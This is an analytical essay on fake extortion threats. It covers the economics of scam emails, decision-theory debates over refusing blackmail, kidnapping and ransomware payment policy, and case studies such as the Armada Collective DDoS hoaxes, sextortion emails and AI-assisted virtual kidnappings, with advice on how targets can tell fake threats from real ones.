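Fakers don't have to approach targets at random. The Nigerian prince who wanted $5 up front was attempting an advance-fee fraud. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asks why these fraudsters tell a story that so many people recognise. Of the fraudsters' emails collected on one website, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money, and another 34 per cent named some other West African country. The fraudsters already invent corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes, so they could easily claim to be writing from Switzerland instead.

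His answer is that sending emails costs almost nothing, but following up the replies takes a lot of work, which is wasted on anyone who becomes suspicious before sending money. A fraudster who follows up every reply makes a profit only if the share of people who eventually pay is greater than C/(G + C), where C is the cost of pursuing one person and G is the net gain from one who pays. If only 1 per cent will pay, G has to be more than 99 times C.

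Suppose C is $20 and G is $2,000. A plausible email attracts 10,000 replies, including 50 from people who will pay. The fraudster gains $100,000 from them but spends $199,000 on the others, so he loses $99,000. An absurd email attracts only 200 replies, but 20 are from people who will pay. He gains $40,000 from them and spends $3,600 on the others, so he profits by $36,400. The absurd email is more profitable, even though it brings him 30 fewer victims, because it attracts 9,770 fewer people who won't pay.

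Herley supports this explanation with a model and the figures from the website, but doesn't compare what different emails earned. If he is right, a target shouldn't assume that a fraudster will tell the most convincing story he can, because he may make his claim absurd on purpose. People who answer such a claim may also face more fakes than everyone else, because they have shown what they are willing to believe. Herley suggests that someone who has fallen for a Nigerian scam may be more likely to fall for another fraud that offers to recover the lost money.

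He also proposes that people could waste fraudsters' time by replying with no intention of paying. This makes real victims harder to find, so fraudsters have to be choosier about whom they pursue. In one of his examples, cutting the share of potential victims from one in 100,000 to one in a million cuts successful frauds by a factor of 3,500. In the model of threats, raising the cost of faking wouldn't reduce the number of fakes unless it made faking unprofitable altogether, because targets would pay more often. The results differ because Herley assumes a fixed number of gullible people, who don't become more trusting when there are fewer frauds. His assumption seems more realistic for advance-fee fraud, where most people never consider paying.

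Pascal's mugger has less reason to tell an absurd story if he wants only five dollars on the spot. Scaring off sceptics saves him very little effort, because he has no long correspondence to keep up. The story is more useful if he plans to come back, because he learns who will act on a tiny probability.

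## Refusing threats as a policy

The model of fake threats fixed the number of genuine threateners at one. But genuine threateners want money too, and a known policy of refusing may deter them.

Suppose a business owner is known to pay. She receives 20 threats a year, all genuine, and pays $100 each time, which costs her $2,000. If she were known to refuse, 19 of the threateners would leave her alone. The last one threatens people regardless of their policy, and does the harm half the time when a target refuses. If the harm is $1,500, refusing costs her an expected $750 a year, so it is a much better policy than paying.

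When that last threat arrives, though, paying looks better, because she would lose $100 instead of an expected $750. Under her policy, she still accepts the larger loss, because the same policy has kept the other 19 away.

If the harm is $10,000, refusing costs an expected $5,000 a year, so she does better by paying everyone. The two policies cost the same when the harm is $4,000.

### When the threat has already arrived

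Decision theorists disagree about what she should do when she faces the last threatener. Someone who follows causal decision theory compares the future effects of each act. If refusing today would discourage threats next year, that counts in favour of refusing. But if nobody will ever hear of her answer, refusing achieves nothing, and she should pay the $100.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, argue against this with a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. Since publication would cost her money too, she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The victim then gets a letter explaining all this.

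A victim who reasons causally pays $1,000 because the alternative is losing $1 million. The blackmailer can predict this, so she starts the program. Before any of this happened, the same victim would have paid for a way to commit herself to refusing.

Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, treats a choice as the result of a decision procedure that other people may be able to predict. The victim asks what would happen if her procedure resulted in payment, and what would happen if it resulted in refusal. In the first case the blackmailer foresees the payment, and the victim loses $1,000. In the second, the blackmailer nearly always foresees the refusal and never starts the program. If she wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, refusing costs an average of $900. The victim should therefore refuse, even with the letter in her hand and even though the letter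 tells her that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her. At an error rate above 0.1 per cent she should pay. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she pays, apparently a slip for 0.11.)

The business owner compared her two policies in the same way. The blackmailer's errors correspond to the threatener who takes no notice.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, reaches the same answer by slightly different reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain it with the example of an artificial agent that trades on the stock market. A researcher who can predict the agent from its source code has a virus that would cost each of them $150 million, and will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay $100 million to stop it. An agent that reasons causally pays once the virus is out. Yet someone who reasoned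 causally while designing the agent would build it to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should choose among policies, rules that assign an action to each possible observation. It picks the best rule without first taking account of what it has observed, then follows that rule.

A causal reasoner could often get the same benefit by committing itself early, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a case where it wouldn't want to. The researcher copies the agent's original code, and the agent then has a chance to alter itself so that it will refuse to pay. It reasons that altering itself now can't change the copy, and so can't affect the researcher's prediction. The alteration would only stop it from paying $100 million if he released the virus, when refusing would cost it $150 million. By their calculation, it might give up $49 million to avoid the alteration. Updateless decision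 theory deals with this by adding a second idea, that the agent should suppose every copy or accurate model of its procedure will reach the same conclusion as it does.

That idea is hard to make precise. A procedure's answer is fixed, so asking what would follow if it had given a different one is like asking what would follow if a correct sum had come out differently. Soares and Fallenstein say nobody has a fully satisfactory way to reason about such questions.

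A target should refuse some demands for reasons other than deterrence. In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would cost her $1 million. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. He writes to her only if either there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000 on getting the letter, or there are termites and she won't. The letter explains this. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by what one should expect on learning that one had done it. Once she has the letter, she can infer from paying that the house is sound and from refusing that it is infested, so someone who follows the theory pays. But paying doesn't remove any termites, and under both causal and functional decision theory she should keep her money.

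The example also clears up an ambiguity in the formula for the difference made by paying. The two probabilities in the formula must describe the effect of her answer, and her answer has no effect on whether she has termites. Given the letter, the probability of termites is 1 if she refuses and 0 if she pays, but using those numbers would seem to make the strongest possible case for a payment that changes nothing about the termites.

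### Schwarz's dollar

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz imagines that you have a secret that would ruin you if it became public, and that you can keep it hidden by paying a blackmailer $1, once. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you know that you will never be in a similar position again. Schwarz thinks it would be "insane" not to pay. Functional decision theorists point out that people who refuse to pay seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz considers this irrelevant because you have already been blackmailed, and nothing you choose now will change that. He admits that he can't prove this from premises the other side would accept.

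Yudkowsky and Soares say that people who follow their theory end up richer. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people are compared. If a million people would refuse the mechanical blackmailer and another million would pay, her error rate of 0.09 per cent means that 900 of the refusers get the letter and lose $1 million each, or $900 million in total. All the payers get it and lose $1,000 each, or $1 billion in total. The refusers lose less as a group, but among people who get the letter, each refuser loses a thousand times as much as each payer. Schwarz accepts that the group comparison would matter to an engineer deciding what sort of agent to build, but he doesn't think it settles what someone holding a letter should do.

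A commenter on his post objected that the second comparison describes an impossible case, since a perfect predictor would never send the letter to someone who was going to refuse. That is true, but Schwarz had in mind a predictor who is occasionally wrong. Another reply, which a reader relayed to him, is that the person deciding may not be the real victim. She may exist only in the blackmailer's prediction, and probably does if she is going to refuse. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him hypothetical. The reply he rejected has some force if the blackmailer predicts people by simulating them in enough detail that the simulations have the same thoughts. A blackmailer who relies on gossip and a hunch creates no such simulation, so the person deciding can't be one.

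Schwarz also suggests that pride can provide the benefits of refusing. Someone who prefers ruin to giving in will refuse under ordinary causal decision theory, and blackmailers who know this will avoid him. Defenders of functional decision theory object that this changes what the victim wants and so replaces the problem with an easier one. It does, but it is probably closer to how people manage to refuse in practice. The pride would have to be strong, since in the mechanical case the victim must be willing to give up $999,000 for the satisfaction of not paying.

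For most targets, this dispute matters less than the examples suggest. Threateners are poor predictors, other people hear how the target responded, and those who have paid once tend to be threatened again by the same person. A causal reasoner therefore has good, ordinary reasons to refuse. The theories give different advice when the threatener predicts well and the encounter is secret and won't be repeated. In that case, Schwarz seems right that neither side has an argument the other must accept.

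### Threateners who take no notice

Refusing protects a target only from people who know her policy and care about it. A threatener can respond by threatening everyone and carrying out his threats no matter how targets behave, hoping they will learn that refusing doesn't help. If six such people threatened the business owner instead of one, refusing would cost her $4,500 a year even with the harm at $1,500. Each side wants the other to have to adapt to its policy, and being rational doesn't determine which side commits first. DiGiovanni discusses this kind of conflict between advanced AI systems in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, but finds several of the specific arguments for that conclusion unconvincing and overconfident.

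A target can soften her policy without attracting more threats by paying at random. The idea comes from a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. A player offered only $4 can accept slightly less than five times in six, so that the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 he would get from an even split. Similarly, if a threat costs $20 to make and the demand is $100, a target can pay 19 per cent of the time and the threatener will still expect to lose money. Against the man who threatens $10,000 of damage regardless, this cuts the business owner's expected cost from $5,000 to about $4,070. That is still more than the $2,000 it would cost to pay everyone, and when a threat costs only $1 to make, she can almost never pay without attracting more.

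Refusing threats as a policy does not solve the problem of Pascal's mugger, because 3^^^^3 deaths outweigh all the harm that deterrence prevents if even one threatener in a trillion ignores the policy.

Refusing is better, however large the harm, if enough threateners take the money and do the harm anyway. Suppose 3 per cent of the business owner's threateners are like this. If she pays all 20, she should expect 0.6 harmful acts a year, compared with 0.5 if she refuses, so paying costs more and leads to more harm. At 2 per cent, paying leads to 0.4 harmful acts, and she should pay once the harm exceeds $20,000. A target facing the mugger would need to know how many such beings her payments attract and how many of them keep their word, and she has no way to find out.

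### Threats, warnings and offers

Refusing makes sense only against harms that somebody threatens in order to be paid, so a target with this policy still has to ask about intent. A driver who sees a boulder rolling towards her should swerve. If boulders fall naturally, her policy won't change how many fall. But if a man on the hillside is rolling them down so that he can charge drivers for safe passage, a policy of refusing to pay may greatly affect how many he rolls.

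In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling says that a person makes a threat when he says he will respond to someone else's choice by doing something he would clearly prefer not to do when the time came. A lender who says he will repossess a house unless the owner keeps up the mortgage is not making a threat by this definition, because without the payments he would rather have the house. He is telling her what he will do in his own interest, and if she ignored him on principle, she would soon lose the house.

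Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if it makes the consequences of refusing worse than they would otherwise have been, and an offer if it makes the consequences of agreeing better. "Expected" can mean either what people predict or what morality requires, and where these differ, Nozick uses whichever the recipient would prefer. A slave owner who beats a slave every day and proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for a favour is therefore making a threat, even though the slave would be better off than usual. Nozick also discusses an employer who tells workers that the factory will close if they vote for a union. The employer is giving a warning if the union's demands would put him out of business, but making a threat if he would close the factory only because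 he had said so to influence the vote.

The online discussion *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* raises two cases that are harder to classify. In one, a wife asks her husband for money to stay with him. If she wants a divorce and would otherwise get one, she is giving up something she wants by staying, and both tests classify her proposal as an offer (leaving aside any duty to stay). If she has no wish to leave and mentions divorce only to get the money, both classify it as a threat. Since the husband hears the same words either way, a policy of refusing would end his marriage if she does want a divorce, though it would save him money if she doesn't.

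The other case is a trader who sells food to starving families at a high price. By Nozick's test, this is a threat if he ought to give them the food, which is why the contributor calls it extortion. By Schelling's test, it isn't a threat if he can sell the food elsewhere for the same price, because he loses nothing by turning a family away. If the families are his only customers, he would rather take less than let the food rot, so insisting on the full price is a threat. A family deciding whether to hold out should use Schelling's test, because refusing can't bring down a price that someone else will pay. Nozick's test is better for deciding whether the trader has wronged them.

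Schelling's test needs care when applied to people who act to protect a reputation. An extortionist who breaks windows to impress the rest of the street does want to break the target's window if the target refuses to pay. But he wants to only because he expects the neighbors to pay, and if they were known never to pay, he would have no use for the reputation. The target should therefore ask whether the extortionist would still do the harm if nobody ever paid extortionists.

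Mistaking a warning for a threat can cost more than the policy saves. Suppose that, besides the 20 threats, the business owner gets two messages a year from a builder, each offering to mend a fault he has noticed in her roof for $100. Each fault she ignores costs her $1,500. Paying everyone costs $2,200 a year. Refusing everyone costs $3,750, made up of $750 for the remaining threatener and $3,000 for the roof. If she can tell the builder from the extortionists, she can pay only him, and her total cost is $950. Extortionists also know that warnings are worth heeding, so a man collecting protection money may phrase his threat as one, remarking that a lot of shops in the area seem to catch fire.

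### Kidnappings

Researchers have studied refusal more closely in kidnapping than in any other form of extortion. Selten's *A Simple Game Model of Kidnapping* (1977) explains why families pay. The kidnapper gains nothing by killing the hostage once the family has answered, but Selten assumes he may do it anyway, and that the risk rises as the offer falls further below the demand. Suppose the family would give $1 million to save the hostage, and the risk falls steadily from 25 per cent if they offer nothing to zero if they meet the demand. Leaving aside the chance that the police catch him, the kidnapper can then demand up to $200,000 and be paid in full. At that demand, offering nothing would cost the family an expected $250,000, and offering half would cost about $212,500. The family makes this choice after the kidnapping, when refusing can no longer deter it. The model shows how a small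 risk of irrational violence can make kidnapping profitable, but it doesn't show how many kidnappings refusing to pay would prevent.

Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not to Bargain*, ask whether a government can prevent hostage-taking by announcing in advance that it will never negotiate. Once terrorists hold hostages, the government may find refusing worse than giving in, and terrorists who foresee this won't believe the announcement. The announcement prevents every attack only if terrorists believe it completely and have nothing to gain from an attack except concessions. A group that wants publicity, or wants to kill the hostages, may take them anyway. This result comes from a model, which identifies the conditions for the policy to work but not how often they hold.

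The statistical evidence is mixed. In *Why Concessions Should Not Be Made to Terrorist Kidnappers*, Brandt, George and Sandler (2016) compared groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They estimated that successful negotiations by terrorists led to 64 to 87 per cent more kidnappings between 2001 and 2013, depending on the group, and 26 to 57 per cent more over the period from 1978. A study like this can show that kidnappings rise after concessions, but it is harder to show why. A group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages, and governments often pay in secret.

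*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (Mellon, Bergen and Sterman, 2017), a report for the think tank New America on Western hostages taken since 2001, found no clear sign that refusing to pay had protected Americans. Jihadist groups freed 81 per cent of the hostages from European Union countries and 25 per cent of the Americans. Jenkins (2018), reviewing the American policy for the RAND Corporation, also found little convincing evidence that it deters kidnappers. Comparing nationalities can't settle whether refusing deters kidnappers, because Americans and Italians don't travel to the same places in the same numbers, and a gang that seizes a foreigner at a roadblock may learn his nationality only afterwards.

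These findings conflict less than they appear to. The survival figures cover people who have already been kidnapped, and paying almost certainly helps them, but the best evidence suggests that concessions lead to more kidnappings overall. Even so, a single country's refusal may do little for its own citizens if kidnappers can't tell, or don't care, where their victims come from. That country then bears the harm of refusing, while other countries get much of the benefit.

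### Bans on ransomware payments

A law against paying is one way to make refusal believable. It moves the decision from the victim, who has strong reasons to pay, to a legislature that can consider all the attacks together.

So far, governments have mostly applied such laws to themselves. North Carolina in 2021 and Florida in 2022 prohibited state and local bodies from paying ransoms after cyberattacks, and North Carolina's law also forbids them to communicate with the attackers. In January 2025, Britain's Home Office proposed a ban on payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. That July the government said it would go ahead, and that other organisations would have to notify the authorities before paying. Australia still lets larger businesses pay, but since May 2025 they have had to report any ransom payment within 72 hours.

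It is hard to learn much from the bans in the two American states. Attackers often send the same malicious emails everywhere and find out later whom they have caught, so a ban in one state may not change whom they attack. Many victims don't report attacks, and a ban gives those who pay another reason to keep quiet. A fall in reported payments could therefore mean that fewer victims are paying or that fewer are admitting it. A better test would compare similar organisations inside and outside a ban, before and after it began, using mandatory reports from both groups.

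There is some evidence of what happens when, without a ban, victims become less willing to pay. Coveware, a company that negotiates with attackers on victims' behalf, reported that the share of its cases ending in payment fell from 85 per cent in early 2019 to 25 per cent in late 2024. Attacks continued anyway. Coveware's clients aren't typical of all victims, and attacks might have grown faster if more had paid. But the result is what one would expect if attacks are cheap. Like the fakers who spent $1 to demand $100, attackers who spend $1,000 to demand $100,000 profit as long as more than one victim in a hundred pays.

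A partial ban has to get below that figure among the organisations it covers, and attackers have to know which ones those are. The organisations also differ in how much they could lose. A school that can restore last week's files is like the business owner facing $1,500 of damage, and should welcome a rule that keeps attackers away. A hospital that can't treat patients is closer to the $10,000 case. Exempting hospitals would spare them the worst losses, but attackers would then know they could still expect hospitals to pay.

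## How well fake threats are recognised in practice

A policy of refusing threats but heeding warnings is useful only to a target who can tell them apart, and a target who decides case by case has to recognise fake threats. Most people would start by asking whether the person making the threat looks or sounds as if he means it.

### Judging by manner

Psychologists have often tested this kind of judgement, usually by asking volunteers which speakers are lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges, who had no training or special aids and had to decide in real time. The judges were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths but only 47 per cent of the lies.

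The shopkeeper would learn little from meeting the writer of her note. Judges believe 61 per cent of honest speakers and 53 per cent of liars, so if he seemed serious, the likelihood ratio would be 61 to 53, or about 1.15. Her estimate that he is serious would rise from 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent. If he seemed to be bluffing, it would fall to 1.7 per cent. The expected cost of refusing would be about £11.50 in the first case and £8.30 in the second, so she should keep her £20 either way. The brick by the flowerpot was much stronger evidence, with a likelihood ratio of six to one.

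Bond and DePaulo later looked for people who are unusually good at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the best individual score was about 75 per cent, no higher than guessing would have produced among so many people. With 16 speakers to judge, one person in 26 would get at least 12 (75 per cent) right by guessing. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones. A separate meta-analysis of 108 studies, with 16,537 subjects, found that police officers and judges were no more accurate than students, and that people who felt confident were no more accurate than those who didn't.

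In *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail*, Hartwig (2011) considers whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs. According to Levine (2018), people everywhere hold the doubtful belief that liars avoid eye contact. But correcting such beliefs might not help much, because researchers who reviewed 158 possible signs of lying found that most were unrelated to it and the rest were generally only weakly related.

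The experiments also differ from real threats in how many of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data with attention to the usual practice of presenting equal numbers of lies and truths. If 98 per cent of threatening notes are jokes, judges with the same habits would classify only 47 per cent of the notes correctly, while someone who called every note a joke would be right 98 per cent of the time. (That doesn't make ignoring every note the best decision, since a mistake about a serious one can be very expensive.)

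Even a perfect lie detector would reveal only whether the threatener believes what he is saying, but the target needs to know what he will do. A father who threatens to cancel the family holiday may fully mean it when he says it and change his mind a few minutes later.

### Making a threat and posing one

In the 1990s, the psychologist Robert Fein and the agent Bryan Vossekuil led the US Secret Service's Exceptional Case Study Project. It examined 83 people known to have attacked a prominent public figure in the United States since 1949, or to have approached one intending to attack. The researchers used official records and interviewed some of the attackers. Fewer than one in ten had sent a direct threat to the target or to the police beforehand.

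Fein and Vossekuil therefore distinguished making a threat from posing one. They advised investigators to look at what a person was doing, such as getting a weapon or finding out where the target would be, whether or not he had threatened anybody.

This is good advice for bodyguards, but the figure does not show how likely someone who makes a threat is to attack. The project started with attackers and asked how many had made threats, whereas a target who receives a threat needs to know how many people who make threats go on to attack. Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people send threats and 10 attack someone, and that only one of the 10 attackers sent a threat. The chance that someone who sent a threat will attack is then one in 1,000, compared with about one in 111,000 for everyone else. In this example, people who send threats are about a hundred times more likely to attack,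 even though nine in ten attackers sent no threat. The project had no comparison group of people who made threats and did nothing, and it could not count people who made threats but did not attack because the police visited them early.

The finding also has little bearing on extortion, because an extortionist has to make a demand to collect any money, whereas an assassin who announces his plan only makes it harder to carry out.

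Figures on bomb threats are easy to misread in the same way. Graeme Newman's police guide *Bomb Threats in Schools* (2005) gives a federal count of 1,055 incidents between 1990 and early 2002 in which someone placed a bomb on school premises in the United States. Only 14 of these (1.3 per cent) came with a warning. This doesn't show what percentage of threats were genuine, which would require a count of threats. If schools received 5,000 threats a year, about one in 4,300 would have been genuine, but the 5,000 is a guess because many hoaxes never enter a national record.

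The share of fake threats that are recognised can also be much higher. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the Irish Republican Army often telephoned bomb warnings using code words that the authorities recognised. A hoaxer could imitate the caller's accent and urgency but didn't know the code word.

Some threats are impossible to carry out. On 13 December 2018, people across the United States and Canada received emails claiming that there was a bomb in their building and demanding $20,000 in bitcoin. To carry out the threats, the sender would have needed accomplices to plant bombs in a huge number of places on the same day. Police searched many of the buildings and found nothing.

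### The Armada Collective

The best-documented case of fake extortion involves threats to websites. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many computers flood a site with traffic until ordinary visitors can't reach it. A gang called DD4BC made money by threatening such attacks, and Recorded Future's *DD4BC, Armada Collective, and the Rise of Cyber Extortion* cites a count of 141 confirmed attacks by July 2015. That autumn, a group calling itself the Armada Collective began doing the same. In an email reproduced in Cluley's *More websites hit by Armada Collective DDoS blackmail attacks*, the group demanded 20 bitcoins by Friday and said it would immediately attack for 15 minutes to prove that this was not a hoax.

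Police arrested two suspected members of DD4BC in December 2015. The following March, businesses started receiving emails from the "Armada Collective" again. *Empty DDoS Threats* (Prince, 2016) describes what Prince's company, Cloudflare, which protects websites against DDoS attacks, learned about them. More than 100 of Cloudflare's existing and prospective customers had received the emails. The senders wanted between 10 and 50 bitcoins, then worth about $4,600 to $23,000, and the amount seemed unrelated to the size or wealth of the business. Cloudflare and the other security firms it consulted could not find any attack by these senders, although nearly all the threatened organisations Cloudflare knew of had refused to pay.

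The emails assured recipients that the senders would know who had paid. But Prince's company found that the senders had told several victims to send the same amount to the same Bitcoin address during the same period. Payments to a Bitcoin address are public, but the record doesn't name the people who made them.

Two companies, A and B, might receive the same email. If A pays, the sender sees 10 bitcoins arrive but cannot tell which company sent them. He can attack both companies, attack neither, or choose between them at random. In each case, A runs the same risk as B, so the probability of harm is the same after a payment (*s*) as after a refusal (*r*). A can work this out without knowing what the sender wants or whether he can attack anyone.

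This argument has two possible gaps. Company A could tell the sender that the payment was its own, but according to the emails, nobody would read replies. The sender might also attack everyone if no money came in. A's payment could then help to prevent an attack, but it would protect B just as much as A, and with more than 100 recipients, A's payment would rarely determine whether the attack happened.

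The shared address is also evidence about intent. Creating a new Bitcoin address is free, so someone who planned to spare the companies that paid would be expected to give each company its own. Paine makes this point about a later set of emails in *Lizard Squad Ransom Threats*. Suppose one genuine extortionist in 20 would carelessly use a single address for everybody, and nine bluffers in ten would do so because they don't need to know who has paid. The shared address then favours a bluff by 18 to 1. Separate addresses would be much weaker evidence of a genuine threat, because a bluffer can create them just as easily.

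MELANI's *Information Assurance Situation in Switzerland and Internationally* (2016), a report by the Swiss government's centre for monitoring cyberattacks, describes another clue that the threats were fake. The senders made so many on the same day that carrying them out would have taken enormous capacity, and they skipped the demonstration attack.

The lack of attacks would not quite have justified refusing to pay on its own, but the shared address did. A company that would lose $200,000 if its site went down should pay $4,600 if doing so lowers the probability of an attack by more than 2.3 percentage points. When no attacks follow 100 threats, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It could be higher still, because this calculation treats the 100 emails as independent cases when one person may have sent them all.

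The wording of the emails didn't help distinguish fake threats from genuine ones. The imitators, who apparently couldn't carry out an attack, copied the genuine group's emails almost line by line, and both groups claimed attacks of more than one terabit per second. The genuine group was exaggerating too, since Prince writes that Cloudflare and other firms never saw it exceed 60 gigabits per second, about a seventeenth of the claimed figure.

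Prince cites an analyst at Chainalysis, a firm that traces Bitcoin payments, who found that victims had sent more than $100,000. At the prices demanded, $100,000 would be between 5 and 22 payments. These victims weren't necessarily foolish, since a company that sees only its own email can't tell that others were given the same Bitcoin address. Companies could discover this only by comparing their emails or reporting them to someone who collected them.

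The emails had urged recipients to look up the Armada Collective on Google, where the top result was soon Cloudflare's article exposing the fraud. Within days this publicity had stopped those emails, but security firms had counted at least 500 identical ones from a group calling itself the Lizard Squad, again with a single payment address. Imperva (2016) reproduces the new text, in which the senders claim that they will automatically know who has paid. They may have realised that recipients would wonder about this, but they gave no evidence for the claim.

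### Demonstrations and later attacks

Some attacks in the group's name were real. Radware's *Swiss Online Retailers Under Attack* describes failures at Swiss online shops in March 2016, which the government's computer emergency team suspected the Armada Collective of causing. The news site Softpedia says it was attacked for at least 12 hours after it published an article about the people Cloudflare had exposed. IT Finanzmagazin's *Das Ziel seien Banken* (2016) reports that in August 2016 a group using the Armada Collective name sent demands to several financial institutions and launched a warning attack of 90 gigabits per second.

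Prince's claim was about the threats sent that spring, and Softpedia was writing about the senders, not refusing a demand from them. Still, these reports make it risky to assume that the senders couldn't attack. The argument from the shared address doesn't depend on that assumption, because even if the senders did attack, a company that paid would have been no safer than one that refused.

A demonstration attack is a poor predictor of a second attack. MELANI observed in the second half of 2015 that even the original Armada Collective usually stopped after one demonstration and hoped the victim would be frightened enough to pay. In 2020, people using the names Armada Collective and Fancy Bear sent a new wave of demands. Akamai's *Ransom Demands Return* (2020) reports attacks of almost 200 gigabits per second, but as of 24 August the company knew of no case in which the threatened second attack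 had come after the deadline passed.

It turned out to be too early to judge that. In a bulletin from early September, quoted by Red Sky Alliance, the FBI said that most institutions had either seen no further activity after six days or had successfully dealt with it, but that several prominent ones had suffered further attacks that affected their operations. Since thousands of institutions had been threatened, the probability of a serious second attack was still low but not zero.

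Paying an attacker can also fail to stop the attacks because someone else is attacking too. ProtonMail, a Swiss email service, came under attack on 3 November 2015 and paid a ransom of about $6,000. The attacks continued, and even the Armada Collective distanced itself from them. ProtonMail concluded that a second attacker was involved, and MELANI thinks this attacker may have heard about the first attack from the company's own public statements. The original group may have been willing to stop, but it had no control over the second attacker.

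### Sextortion emails

A similar fraud works on private individuals. The sender claims to have hacked the recipient's webcam and filmed him watching pornography, and threatens to send the video to everyone he knows unless he pays in bitcoin. As proof, the sender often quotes one of the recipient's old passwords.

Paquet-Clouston and colleagues (2019), in *Spams Meet Cryptocurrencies*, analysed more than 4.3 million of these emails and traced the payments through Bitcoin's public records. They estimated that the senders had taken at least $1.3 million in 11 months, and that a single operation probably handled the finances of most of the campaigns. If the average victim paid $500, about 2,600 people paid. Nobody knows how many emails were sent in total, so the share of recipients who paid can't be calculated.

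The password shows that the sender has a list of stolen passwords, which criminals trade by the million, but it is almost no evidence that he has a video. A sender who had one could easily attach a single frame, so the lack of a frame suggests that he is bluffing.

This reasoning doesn't apply to all sextortion. In many cases, the criminal really does have intimate pictures, having persuaded the victim to send them. CyberScoop reports that the FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion reports in 2025, and that more than 5,700 of them were passed on to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Statistics on the mass emails would badly mislead a teenager who has sent someone a picture. For that victim, the question is what payment would achieve, since a blackmailer who still has the pictures can always ask for more.

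The FBI received 89,129 extortion complaints in 2025, according to Security Point Break's *Fraud, Not Hacking, Drove 2025 Cyber Losses* (2026), and CyberScoop puts the losses at $122.5 million, or about $1,400 a complaint. We can't tell from these totals how often people recognise a fake, because they combine genuine threats with fake ones, and people who see through an email and delete it have little reason to report it.

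### Kidnappers without a hostage

In a virtual kidnapping, a criminal demands a ransom for someone he has never met. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims* (December 2025) warns that criminals alter photographs from social media to look like pictures of a hostage. The altered pictures may leave out a tattoo or get the proportions of the body wrong, so criminals sometimes send them in messages that soon disappear. SlashGear's *FBI Warns Americans Of 'Proof-Of-Life' Photo Scam That Creates Panic In Minutes* dates another warning to February 2026, and KIRO 7's *FBI warns of AI-driven ‘virtual kidnappings’* also describes the use of cloned voices.

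Knutsson (2026), in *AI voice scam traps mom in 5-hour kidnapping nightmare*, describes how Deborah Del Mastro, a Navy veteran, heard what sounded like her terrified daughter on the phone. She sent $5,400 during the five-hour ordeal before learning that it was a hoax. For *Fake photos, real fear*, the Florida television station Action News Jax showed fake images to parents, all of whom initially believed them. However, the station interviewed only a few parents and did not compare their reactions to fake pictures with their reactions to real ones. Such images are understandably persuasive, because a photograph of a bound hostage used to be hard to produce without a hostage. Now almost anyone can make one, so it is weaker evidence of a real kidnapping than it used to be.

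A parent who doubts the caller may still have good reason to pay, in a small version of Pascal's mugging. Suppose she thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that he is a real kidnapper who will kill her daughter if she refuses and release her if she pays. Paying $5,400 is then worthwhile if she values her daughter's life at more than $54 million, as many parents would.

The mother can check by calling her daughter. The FBI advises people to try to contact the supposed hostage before they consider paying, and to agree on a code word with their family in advance. If the daughter answers her own phone and gives the code word, the caller is almost certainly a fraud. If she doesn't answer, the mother learns much less. Someone who is safe might miss three calls in ten, while a hostage would miss nearly all of them, so silence raises the odds that the daughter is a hostage by a factor of about three.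 The probability rises to roughly one in 3,000, and the threshold for paying falls to about $16 million. The mother should keep calling and get someone else to help.

Criminals who fake a kidnapping often insist that the victim stay on the line, so that she can't check whether her daughter is safe. A real kidnapper would also want to prevent a call to the police, but he would have much less reason to stop a mother from ringing a daughter he was holding. An instruction not to ring the daughter is therefore better evidence of whether the kidnapping is real than the caller's tone of voice.

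Checking is harder when someone really is missing. The FBI's *Scammers Target Families Who Post Missing Persons on Social Media* describes a family that posted a telephone number while searching for a woman. Callers claimed to have abducted her, and one pretended to be her. She had never been abducted, and investigators later found her unharmed. After Nancy Guthrie, the mother of a television presenter, was kidnapped from her home in Arizona, the police worried that impostors would claim to have her. According to BGR's *The FBI Says This Terrifying Photo Scam Could Target Anyone*, her children publicly asked for undisputed proof that she was alive and with the person making the demand. In such cases the family knows that the danger may be real, and has to find out whether this caller has any control over it. They can test that better with a question only the hostage could answer than with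 a picture.

Fake arrest threats are easier to detect in principle. Help Net Security's *Scammers impersonate cops, use arrest threats to extort victims* (2026) cites FBI figures of more than $1.6 billion lost between January 2025 and July 2026 to criminals posing as police officers and other officials. Some wore fake uniforms or built imitation government offices. Scammers who claimed that the victim had missed jury duty or a court date accounted for 6,833 complaints and nearly $36 million in losses, about $5,300 per complaint. The FBI says that real officials never call to demand payment, so the demand alone exposes the threat, unlike in Pascal's mugging. Judging by the losses, many people either don't know this rule or forget it when they are frightened.

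### Ransomware and the promise to delete

Ransomware victims seldom need to ask whether the attacker can hurt them, because he has already locked their files. Many gangs also copy the files before locking them and threaten to publish the copies. These gangs offer a key to unlock the files and promise to delete the copies.

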